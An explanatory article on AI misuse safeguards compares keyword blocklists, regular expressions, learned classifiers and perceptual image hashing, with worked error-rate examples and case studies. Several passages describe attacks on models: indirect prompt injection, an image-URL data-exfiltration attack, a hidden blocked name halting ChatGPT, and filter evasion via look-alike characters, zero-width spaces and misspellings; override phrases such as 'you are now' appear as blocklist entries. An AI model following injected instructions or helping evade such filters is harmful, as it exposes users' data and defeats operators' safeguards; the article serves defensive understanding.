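# Combining rule-based filters with learned classifiers in AI misuse safeguards

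## What rule-based filters and learned classifiers are

Companies that offer AI models to the public use filters to limit misuse, which ranges from harassment and spam to help with building weapons. A filter is software that checks a piece of content, such as a typed question, a photograph or the model's reply, and either allows or blocks it. Most filters are of two kinds. A *rule-based filter* applies a criterion that a person wrote, such as a list of banned words, a pattern that matches phone numbers or a list of known abuse images. A *learned classifier* is a model that infers its criterion from examples people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it outputs a score for each new item.

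Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. That training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and separate classifiers on the input and output are now standard for the most capable models. Rule-based filters run alongside these classifiers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, hash matching and blocklists among the parts of the company's detection systems. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells rules and classifiers in a single product. Its guide *Create your guardrail* explains how to turn on an exact-match word filter, custom text patterns and machine-learned content filters.

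### Where a service can check a request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a chat service and asks the model to describe it and email the description to a colleague.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a check on images uploaded to the company's Claude models. Software computes a hash of each image, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. A filter can also check the written request before the model receives it. In the image generator covered by OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers check the text at this stage and block requests that violate policy. A second model then checks both the material that goes into the generator and the finished picture before the user sees it.

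A filter can also act while the model is still writing its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally to produce each word. When the activations match a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety mechanisms. It sorts filters by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer.

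The email differs because it has effects outside the conversation. A model that can send email, run code or use other tools is an *agent*, and the person who misuses it may not be the user. Microsoft (2025) describes *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them when it reads the text on the user's behalf. For this reason, Microsoft's Outlook assistant can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This rule restricts the action, and it applies whatever text the model has read.

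Afterwards, the service can review the account as a whole. Single messages don't always reveal misuse because, as OpenAI points out, a user can spread a harmful project over steps that are each permissible, in different sessions or even from different accounts. OpenAI can place an Astra account under closer monitoring, restrict what it can do, or ban it. A service can also respond to a flag without blocking the request. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the reply.

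### A written criterion and an inferred one

Rule-based filters and learned classifiers differ in where the criterion comes from. A company that enters a competitor's name in the AWS word filter has written the whole criterion itself. The filter blocks messages that contain exactly that name, so anyone who can read the list can predict every decision.

To build a learned spam filter, people label emails as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels. The model then scores unlabelled emails. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the same example because the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by excluding systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The legal distinction differs slightly, though. The Commission counts early medical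 expert systems as AI because they draw inferences, but they are rule-based by the origin of their criterion, since human specialists supplied the knowledge in them.

The text of a word list determines the result in each case, but a classifier's written definitions matter only through the labels on its training examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes each of the 13 categories that the company's free moderation model covers, from harassment to graphic violence. Experts labelled examples, and training set the weights that determine the model's scores, without anyone writing down which words should produce a harassment score of 0.8.

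To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score at which the filter switches from allowing to blocking. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. An image-hash filter that looks for near-copies also needs a threshold for how far apart two fingerprints can be and still count as a match.

### Why "deterministic" is the wrong dividing line

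Security engineers often distinguish instead between "deterministic" and "probabilistic" defences. Microsoft uses this distinction and counts Prompt Shields, its trained classifier for prompt injection, as probabilistic. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organisations to combine both kinds.

A learned classifier makes the same decision on the same input as long as its weights and threshold stay fixed, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Suppose training a toy spam classifier has produced three numbers: 2.0 for the word "prize", 1.5 for the word "click", and a starting value of −3.0. The classifier adds up the numbers that apply and converts the total *x* into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). A message with both words has a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. A message with only "prize" has a total of −1.0 and a score of 0.27. With the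 threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks the first message and allows the second every time. Real classifiers have far more weights, but they are just as consistent. The score may express the probability that a message is spam, but the filter computes it without any randomness.

If a person had picked those three numbers by hand, the filter would have been rule-based and would have made the same decisions. The origin of the criterion still matters because it affects what the filter misses. People can write rules only for what they have thought of, and a classifier learns only about content like its training examples.

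A language model's written verdict can involve chance, because such models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. Microsoft gives this step as its example of randomness. The word "probabilistic" fits here because a message that the filter blocked once might pass on a second try.

Microsoft wants a deterministic defence to guarantee that a particular attack will fail. That guarantee comes from blocking the harm itself, not from determinism alone. A word list that blocks "bomb" is deterministic, but it always lets "b0mb" through. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack to Microsoft in which injected text could make the model output an image whose web address contained the user's private data. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker. An application that never loads images from unknown servers is safe from this attack, however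 the attacker words the instructions.

### Filters that are partly written and partly learned

Some filters have a written part and a learned part. Apple's NeuralHash, for instance, uses a neural network to compute an image's fingerprint and then looks the fingerprint up in an explicit list that people compiled. Whether an image counts as "similar" to one on the list depends on the network's learned weights.

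A language model can also classify content using a written policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the model takes a policy and the content to classify as inputs. It returns a decision with its reasoning. A developer can change the criterion by editing the policy, without retraining the model, but how the model applies a phrase such as "actionable instructions" to a given message still depends on what it learned.

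A classifier can also be built using experts' written knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. With such hybrids, asking which part made a given mistake is more useful than arguing over whether the whole system is rule-based or learned.

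### Counting the mistakes

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is harmful content that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is harmless content that it flags. *Recall* is the share of the harmful items that the filter catches. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. The two pull against each other as the threshold moves, so researchers often report *F1*, their harmonic mean:

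F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a filter cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the harmful content is. For example, a service might handle 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags one harmless message in a thousand.

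| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The filter raises about 1,090 flags, of which 90 are correct, so its precision is about 8% and its F1 is about 0.15. More than nine in ten of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, even though it correctly classifies about 99.9% of harmless messages.

Published test results rarely look this bad, because harmful content makes up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a guard that combines three trained detectors with a keyword and pattern filter. The test set for its harmful-content detector held 3,461 unsafe texts and 3,441 neutral ones. On that mix, the same imaginary filter as above would catch about 3,115 unsafe texts and raise three or four false alarms, for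 a precision of 99.9%. On adversarial prompts, the guard itself had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.92. The recall may carry over to a live service if the attacks there are similar, but the precision will not unless harmful prompts are equally common.

A thousand false alarms are a serious problem if they block users, but may be quite acceptable if they only send messages to a second, slower check. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall in this way for topics such as biology and self-harm. The classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a larger reasoning model reviews it.

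### Two filters and one attacker

A second filter helps only with content that the first one misses. An input that both let through is a *shared miss*. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and a grading model judged that 685 of the resulting images violated policy. Of those, the check on the image caught 598 and the check on the prompt caught 529. Together they caught 658, which left 27 shared misses.

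The 27 images that both checks missed are somewhat more than chance would produce. The image check missed 12.7% of the images and the prompt check missed 22.8%, so if their failures were independent, both would have missed about 2.9% of the images, or 20. If the prompt check had caught nothing new, all 87 of the image check's misses would have remained. The two checks therefore failed nearly independently. In the generator's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, they came even closer to independence, with 58 shared misses out of 464 violating images, compared with an expected 56. One plausible reason is that the prompt check examines the words of the request while the image check examines the picture. Both checks are learned, however, so these results don't show how a word list and a classifier would perform on the same text.

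A fixed set of test prompts also leaves out the most important opponent, an *adaptive attacker* who observes a filter's responses and changes the input until it passes. OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and it counts the model as successful against *n* attempts only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This standard is hard to meet because, even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

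For such an attacker, the share of inputs that both filters miss matters less than the effort of finding one of them. This effort, called the *attack cost*, includes queries, time and money. It also includes lost usefulness, since a request disguised heavily enough to pass may no longer get a useful answer. If one simple disguise defeats both the word list and the classifier, the second filter adds almost nothing to the effort. But a misspelling that gets past the list might make the classifier more likely to flag the input, and the attacker then has to search for wording that passes both. The case for running both filters therefore depends on whether they fail on different inputs and whether having both makes it harder to get a harmful input through.

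## Keyword lists and regular expressions

A text rule matches characters without modeling what a message means. As a result, the rule is fast and predictable, but it misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones.

Suppose a company wants to stop people from asking its chat service how to make "ombi", a street drug invented for this example, and an employee puts the word on a blocklist. The employee also has to specify which spellings count as the same word, whether "ombi" counts when it appears inside a longer word, and what the filter should do after a match.

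### Putting text into a standard form

Computers store "O" and "o" as different characters, so a filter that compares them directly will miss a listed word written in capitals, such as "OMBI". *Normalisation* converts text to a standard form before the filter checks it, and the simplest step is to make everything lower case. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist* ignores case, but NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, which documents a filter in the NeMo Guardrails library, gives case-sensitive matching as the default. Sometimes the capitals matter. The sample list in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* blocks "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, presumably because documents are stamped with it, while the lower-case word appears in ordinary emails.

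Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows several ways to store text that looks the same. An "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Latin letters also exist in a wide form made for Chinese and Japanese typesetting. A standard conversion called NFKC merges these variants, but it doesn't change look-alikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "o" looks identical to the Latin one in most fonts, so "ombi" with a Cyrillic first letter passes the filter unless the filter has a table of look-alikes. NFKC also keeps the zero-width space, an invisible character that an attacker can place between two letters, so the filter has to delete it separately.

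More aggressive normalisation catches more disguised terms but also creates accidental matches. If the filter deletes ordinary spaces, it catches "o m b i", but it also finds those four letters in "deaf from birth". Accidental matches are less likely with long, distinctive terms than with short ones.

### Finding the term

PromptGate's filter looks for a listed term anywhere in the text, so "foo" also matches "foobar". The keyword filter in ByteChef, a tool for building AI agents, requires a word boundary on each side, so "cat" matches "the cat sat" but not "category". Here is how the two methods handle four messages when "ombi" is on the list and the filter ignores case:

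| Message | Match anywhere | Match whole words |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I make OMBI?" | Blocks | Blocks |
| "How do I make ombbi?" | Allows | Allows |
| "How do I make those blue festival pills?" | Allows | Allows |
| "Can I combine ibuprofen and paracetamol?" | Blocks | Allows |

Whole-word matching avoids blocking the question about painkillers, but it would miss the plural "ombis". NVIDIA's guide warns that a whole-word pattern for "password" matches neither "passwords" nor "mypassword". The prebuilt keyword categories in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, match single words only as whole words but match phrases anywhere in the text.

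Word boundaries also depend on the language. ByteChef's filter rejects a match if there is a letter directly before or after the term. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and Unicode classifies its characters as letters, so this rule would miss a listed Chinese word in the middle of a sentence. A filter for Chinese has to match terms anywhere in the text or split sentences into words first.

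Searching for each term separately is slow when the list is long, and AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* allows up to 10,000 custom entries. The Aho–Corasick algorithm instead compiles the whole list into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for which state each character leads to. Each state represents the longest run of recent characters that begins a listed term. For example, if the list contains "ombi" and "bingo" and the text is "ombingo", the automaton matches "ombi" after four letters. Because "bi" also begins "bingo", it continues from there and matches "bingo" three letters later. The automaton never rereads text, and adding terms to the list barely slows it down.

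A *regular expression* describes a set of strings instead of a single one. In NVIDIA's examples, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, the form of a US Social Security number, and `api[_-]?key` matches "apikey", "api-key" and "api_key". For the invented drug, `\bo+m+b+i+s?\b` allows repeated letters and a plural, so it catches both "ombbi" and "ombis". It misses "omby" because the rule's writer has to foresee each kind of misspelling. A looser rule could match any word that differs from "ombi" by one letter, but it would also block questions about combi boilers.

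### Exceptions and actions

An exception is a phrase that cancels a match. The service might exempt "ombi withdrawal" so that people can ask for medical help. But if the exception cancels every match in the message, an attacker can add "ombi withdrawal" to a request for the recipe. It is safer to cancel only the match that overlaps the exempt phrase.

Filters respond to a match in different ways. LiteLLM can reject the request or replace the matched text with a tag such as "[EMAIL_REDACTED]" and send the rest to the model. Microsoft's blocklists return an error if the prompt contains a match and cut off the model's answer if the match appears there. NVIDIA's filter can also check passages that the software retrieves from a knowledge base, and it removes any that match before giving the rest to the model.

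When an answer appears on screen piece by piece, a filter that checks each piece separately misses any keyword split between two pieces, such as one with "om" at the end of the first piece and "bi" at the start of the next. To catch it, the filter has to keep the end of the previous piece and check it together with the next, or hold text back until it has checked enough of it.

### Missing the meaning and blocking the letters

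Normalisation can't make a list complete. A request for "those blue festival pills" doesn't name the drug, and the list can't match on meaning. Misspellings are also a bigger problem with a language model than with a simple search engine. The model can often interpret "ombbi", so an attacker can get past the list and still receive a useful answer.

The *Scunthorpe problem*, named after an English town whose name contains an obscenity, is the blocking of an innocent word because of the letters inside it. In the 1990s AOL's filter stopped residents from registering with the town's name. Whole-word matching fixes this case, but it doesn't help when the listed words themselves have innocent uses. Cloudera's sample list blocks "act as" and "you are now", which people use in jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. A chemistry student who asks how enzymes act as catalysts would trigger the same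 rule. A filter that matches phrases anywhere in the text, as LiteLLM's categories do, would even find "act as" in "the vase arrived intact as promised".

These mistakes can affect some groups more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers assembled to train language models. C4's creators removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

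Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing about 8% of the pages but about 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. This is expected when one listed word is enough to delete a page, because a longer page has more chances to contain one.

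The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among 22 kinds of identity terms, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

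Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The exact rates should be read with caution because the dialect model had learned from tweets and judged pages by their vocabulary, so a reclaimed slur could both push a page into the African American category and get it deleted. Such deletions are harmful because a word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another, and the blocklist removes pages with either use. Dodge and colleagues also pointed out that hateful text can avoid every listed word, and they recommended against using blocklists to build training collections from the web.

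C4 was a training set, so no user saw an error message when its keyword filter deleted a page. In a chat service, the same list would interrupt users mid-conversation.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The news site 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley", had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Developers using OpenAI's API could still produce the names, which indicates that the block was in the ChatGPT product and not in the model's training.

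Hood's case is probably the oldest. ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley.

Zittrain asked OpenAI about the block and reported its answer in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). The company told him that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept generating false claims about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023, and OpenAI still planned to build a more refined tool. "David Mayer" was on the list by mistake, and OpenAI removed it within days of the first reports.

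Zittrain argues that only a coarse filter can guarantee the removal of a particular word, because nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write. This is a fair defence, but the guarantee covers only the exact string of characters. ChatGPT would discuss Zittrain if it included his middle initial, so a false story about him could still have reached a reader under that name. The filter also blocked true statements about him, such as that he helped found the Berkman Klein Center.

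Such a block also lets strangers interrupt someone else's conversation, because the filter reacts to a name regardless of who supplied it or why. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who hadn't noticed the letters wouldn't have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. The attacker only needs the name to reach the filter, whereas the indirect prompt injection attacks described earlier require the model to follow an instruction.

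Blocking a name also causes problems for people who share it, even when there is no attacker. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A milder response from the filter would have reduced the damage in both cases. If the filter had masked the name, the teacher would have received a list with one gap. NVIDIA's method of dropping a matching passage would limit the effect of a planted name to that passage, although a website owner could still plant a name to hide a page.

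### A rule that exhausts the processor

A rule can also cause harm without blocking anything. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and checks it against thousands of rules for signs of attack. On 2 July 2019, it released a new rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. Graham-Cumming (2019) reports in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that one regular expression in the rule used up the processing capacity for web traffic across Cloudflare's worldwide network. Traffic fell by about 80%, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. The outage lasted 27 minutes, until engineers switched off the whole rule system.

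The troublesome part of the expression amounted to `.*.*=.*`. A dot matches any character and a star means any number of them, so `.*` matches any text. One `.*` before the equals sign would have been enough. With two, Cloudflare's matching software tried the different ways of dividing the text between them.

On the text "x=x", the first wildcard matches all three characters, which leaves nothing for the pattern's equals sign to match. The software shortens that match by one character, matches the freed character with the second wildcard, and fails again. This *backtracking* continues until the software finds a match after 23 steps. With twenty x's after the equals sign in the text, it needs 555 steps.

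Text with no equals sign takes more steps, because the software must try every possibility before giving up. The two wildcards can take characters from the start of a string of twenty x's in 231 ways. After trying them all, the software starts again from the second character, then the third, and so on. Graham-Cumming counted 4,067 steps in total. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, so a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as many.

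The new rule was running in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the software still evaluated it on live traffic. Cloudflare's automatic tests checked that the rules stopped attacks and let normal requests through, but did not measure processor time. Some weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against regular expressions that use too much processor time. The company also sent new rules to its whole network within seconds instead of trying them in a few places first.

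Ken Thompson described a better matching method in 1968. It uses an automaton that can be in several states at once, so it follows all the possible divisions of the text together and reads each character only once. Cloudflare decided to move to an engine with this kind of guarantee, either Google's RE2 or Rust's. These engines don't support some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails*, which covers a gateway for AI models, calls for Rust-compatible expressions. NVIDIA's and Cloudera's filters use Python's syntax, and Python's standard engine still backtracks. A careless pattern in a filter on that engine could let attackers slow down the service with one long message.

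### When a rule is the right tool

Rules work best when the target has a fixed form. LiteLLM's documentation includes a pattern for AWS access keys, which begin with "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Ordinary text almost never fits this pattern, and a key with a changed character no longer works. An insider could still encode a key to leak it, but the rule will catch the far more common case of someone pasting one into a chat by mistake. Card numbers and some other personal data also have fixed forms, but drug names don't, because readers will understand many misspellings of them.

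A short list is easier to get right because a person can check every entry for innocent uses. The false alarms from a long list add up. If each of 400 terms appears innocently in one message out of 100,000, the list wrongly flags about 4,000 messages in every million. With 100 harmful messages per million, as in the earlier example, the list raises at least 40 false alarms for every correct flag.

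Operators should also consider how much harm a wrong block could do. Masking a competitor's name by mistake leaves an odd sentence. LiteLLM also offers a keyword rule for suicide, but blocking on a match could turn away someone asking for help, so it makes more sense for a match to trigger a closer check. For discrimination, LiteLLM warns that its keyword rules may flag legitimate discussions and suggests combining them with AI-based filters for critical tasks.

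A developer can test a rule before it blocks anyone. LiteLLM has a mode that only records matches, and AWS lets customers report a listed word without blocking it. The developer can then estimate the rule's precision on real traffic by reading a sample of the flagged messages and counting how many were harmless. Recall is harder to measure because the log doesn't include the harmful messages the rule missed, so someone has to look for them among the messages it didn't flag.

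## Hash matching against lists of known material

Once someone has identified a photograph as illegal, a service can look for further copies of it, even though photographs lack the fixed form that lets a pattern describe an access key. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) share lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images, so a company can check uploads without storing the images themselves.

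Hash matching catches a lot because offenders share the same images repeatedly. *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019) credits a single hash function, PhotoDNA, with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC's tip line received in 2018. Farid, a computer scientist, helped Microsoft develop PhotoDNA.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A *cryptographic hash* depends on every bit of a file. The MD5 function, for example, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins 9e107d9d. Adding a full stop changes the whole string, which then begins e4d909c2. Two different files almost never share such a hash by accident, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. But saving a listed photograph at a slightly lower quality gives it a new hash, even if nobody could see the difference.

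A *perceptual hash* changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Suppose software shrinks a picture to eight squares with brightness values of 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 50 and 30. The average is 105. Writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others gives the hash 11001000. If someone brightens the whole picture by 20, the average also rises by 20 and the hash stays the same. If someone adds a pale logo that raises the last value to 150, the average becomes 120 and the hash becomes 11001001.

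The filter then measures the distance between the new hash and each hash on the list. Here the distance is 1, because one of the eight bits differs. A filter that requires identical hashes would miss the copy with the logo, but a filter with a threshold of 1 would catch it. Either filter would also match an unrelated picture with the same arrangement of light and dark, because the hash records only that arrangement.

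### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and people designed every step by hand. Microsoft has not published the full algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public descriptions. The software converts the image to grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares and measures how strongly the brightness rises and falls in each one, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255 for each square, or 144 numbers (1,152 bits) for the whole image.

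Researchers usually compare two PhotoDNA hashes by their Euclidean distance:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

At a distance of 150, corresponding numbers in the two hashes typically differ by about 12.5. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which distance measure or threshold it uses, so outside researchers have to choose their own.

Facebook open-sourced PDQ, an image-hashing algorithm, in 2019. It splits a shrunken image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, keeps the coarse ones, and uses one bit to record whether each is stronger or weaker than the median. The hash has 256 bits, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ.

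Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check photographs on users' devices before they reached its cloud storage. NeuralHash uses a neural network trained to give similar images similar internal values, then converts those values into 96 bits with a fixed table of numbers. The matching rule therefore relies on a learned function, and nobody can tell from the network's weights which unrelated pictures it will treat as the same. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, but the function is still on its devices.

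A shorter hash has fewer possible values to tell images apart, but a longer one can reveal more about the picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) cites studies in which classifiers identified the kind of object in an image from its 96-bit NeuralHash alone.

### Errors on ordinary portraits

Attackers can alter images to evade a match or cause a false one, but perceptual hashes also produce errors on unaltered photographs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured these errors in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026). They took NeuralHash from an iPhone, ran PhotoDNA from leaked code, and applied both to 202,599 celebrity portraits. Comparing every portrait with every other one gives about 20.5 billion pairs.

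The researchers counted a match between clearly different pictures as a false pair. They also found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the collection and checked how many of these the functions failed to match.

| Function and threshold | False pairs | Similar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | 32 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | 64.7% |

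Raising PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 caught about 6% more of the similar images and multiplied the false pairs by 32. Apple's documents indicate that the company also meant to accept hashes that nearly match, which would probably have lowered NeuralHash's miss rate in practice but would have added false pairs. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and according to the paper the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

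The false pairs are surprising for a 96-bit hash. The first came after about 2^16 portraits, or some 70,000. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two given images would share a hash with a probability of 1 in 2^96. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the first accidental match should then come after roughly 2^48 images, or about 280 trillion (an instance of the "birthday paradox").

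Part of the explanation is that the bits are unbalanced. If bit *i* equals 1 in a share *pᵢ* of images, two random images agree on that bit with probability *pᵢ*² + (1 − *pᵢ*)². This is 0.5 for a balanced bit, but 0.68 for a bit that equals 1 in 80% of images. On the portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside the range that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected of balanced bits. But multiplying the probabilities for all 96 bits lowers the number of images expected before the first match only from 2^48 to about 2^43.5. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that change together, because a bit that can largely be predicted from another adds little information. On portraits, NeuralHash performs about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash.

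PhotoDNA's hashes have twelve times as many bits as NeuralHash's, but PhotoDNA tolerates differences between hashes, which makes most of those bits less useful for telling images apart. At a distance of 175, it does slightly worse on portraits than NeuralHash, with the equivalent of 29 ideal bits. NeuralHash's learned function therefore can't be the only cause of its poor results on portraits. A more likely cause is the portrait collection, in which most people face the camera in the middle of the frame. When shrunk to 26 by 26 pixels, many of these portraits show just a pale oval surrounded by dark hair.

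Tests on other pictures support this explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same test on an equally large set of photographs without people, and neither function produced a false pair. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already reported two natural NeuralHash matches in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present theirs as the first demonstrated. Roboflow searched 1.43 million images, which make about a trillion pairs, so it found one false pair in 500 billion, compared with one in 1.7 billion among the portraits. The difference is around 300-fold, though two matches are too few for a precise rate.

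Apple had promised that its system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Its engineers have said that the system would have acted only after about 30 matches in an account, with further checks before any report. But false matches within an account are not independent. A parent may keep hundreds of similar pictures of the same child, and if one resembles a listed image, the others are more likely to as well. This makes 30 false matches in one account more likely than if they occurred independently, in which case they would be next to impossible.

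### One in 50 billion

Policymakers quote a far lower error rate for PhotoDNA than any found in these tests. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers services that scanned messages under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, puts false alarms at no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing". Its source is Farid's testimony, which gives an expected error rate of about 1 in 50 billion but doesn't describe any test.

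The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so it may have started as a design target. They required the new technology to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and to recognise at least 99% of known images. A tester would have to run about 150 billion harmless images without a false match to confirm the one-in-50-billion figure directly with 95% confidence.

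The portrait test's rate of one false pair in 20.5 billion is not directly comparable with the official figure of one in 50 billion. The test's rate is per pair of images, while the 2008 requirement is per image, and a service compares each image with the whole list. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that NCMEC alone has shared over nine million hashes. At one error per 20.5 billion comparisons, a list of that length would produce a false match for about one upload in 2,300.

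That estimate is much too high for ordinary traffic. It rests on a single false pair and assumes that every upload and every listed image resembles a celebrity portrait. Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material. One false match per 2,300 items would have meant about four million false matches that year. Either Microsoft's reviewers rejected millions of flags, or its false-match rate is far lower because of the mix of images, a stricter threshold or both.

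Other companies' figures can't settle the matter because they are shares of the flagged items rather than of all the images checked. Google reported that human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. At Meta, successful appeals reversed 0.12% of the actions against content. Both numbers describe precision, which depends on how common abuse material is on each service. Meta's number also leaves out users who never appealed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe Meta's number as in line with their own estimates, but the similarity means little because their estimates are shares of all the images checked.

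Some of the errors that reviewers find may come from the list rather than the hash function. If an analyst adds a harmless picture by mistake, the software will match copies of it. A correct match can also point to an innocent person. Wilde reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the suspects' accounts and used them to post the material.

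### Copies, near copies and similar photographs

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA two years before the portrait study and reached a much more favorable conclusion. At distances of 150 to 175, he found no false matches, and about 99% of copies still matched after many common edits. He called that range a good compromise.

The absence of false matches is unsurprising given how few comparisons the tests made. In the larger of his two tests, Steinebach compared 600 photographs of everyday scenes with a collection of 160,000, or about 96 million comparisons. Even at the portrait rate for a distance of 175, that would produce only 0.15 false matches on average. Steinebach wrote that his tests were minimal compared with a service that checks billions of images a day against a larger list, and that such a service might need a lower threshold.

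The two studies also define a miss differently. Steinebach made edited versions of each photograph and counted a miss when PhotoDNA failed to match a version with its original. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used similar pictures already in the collection, including identical images, images with a different colour filter, and separate photographs of the same person in almost the same pose. A filter designed to detect copies has not clearly failed if it treats two photographs taken a second apart as different, though the second may matter as much as the first to an investigator.

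False alarms depend on the same choice. In Steinebach's larger test, the closest match was between a colour and a black-and-white version of one photograph. The next closest, at a distance of 221, was between two pictures that seemed to come from the same series. He regarded this as expected behaviour and noted that forensic investigators use PhotoDNA to find related pictures. A service that reports users to the police because of a match would have to be stricter about what counts as one.

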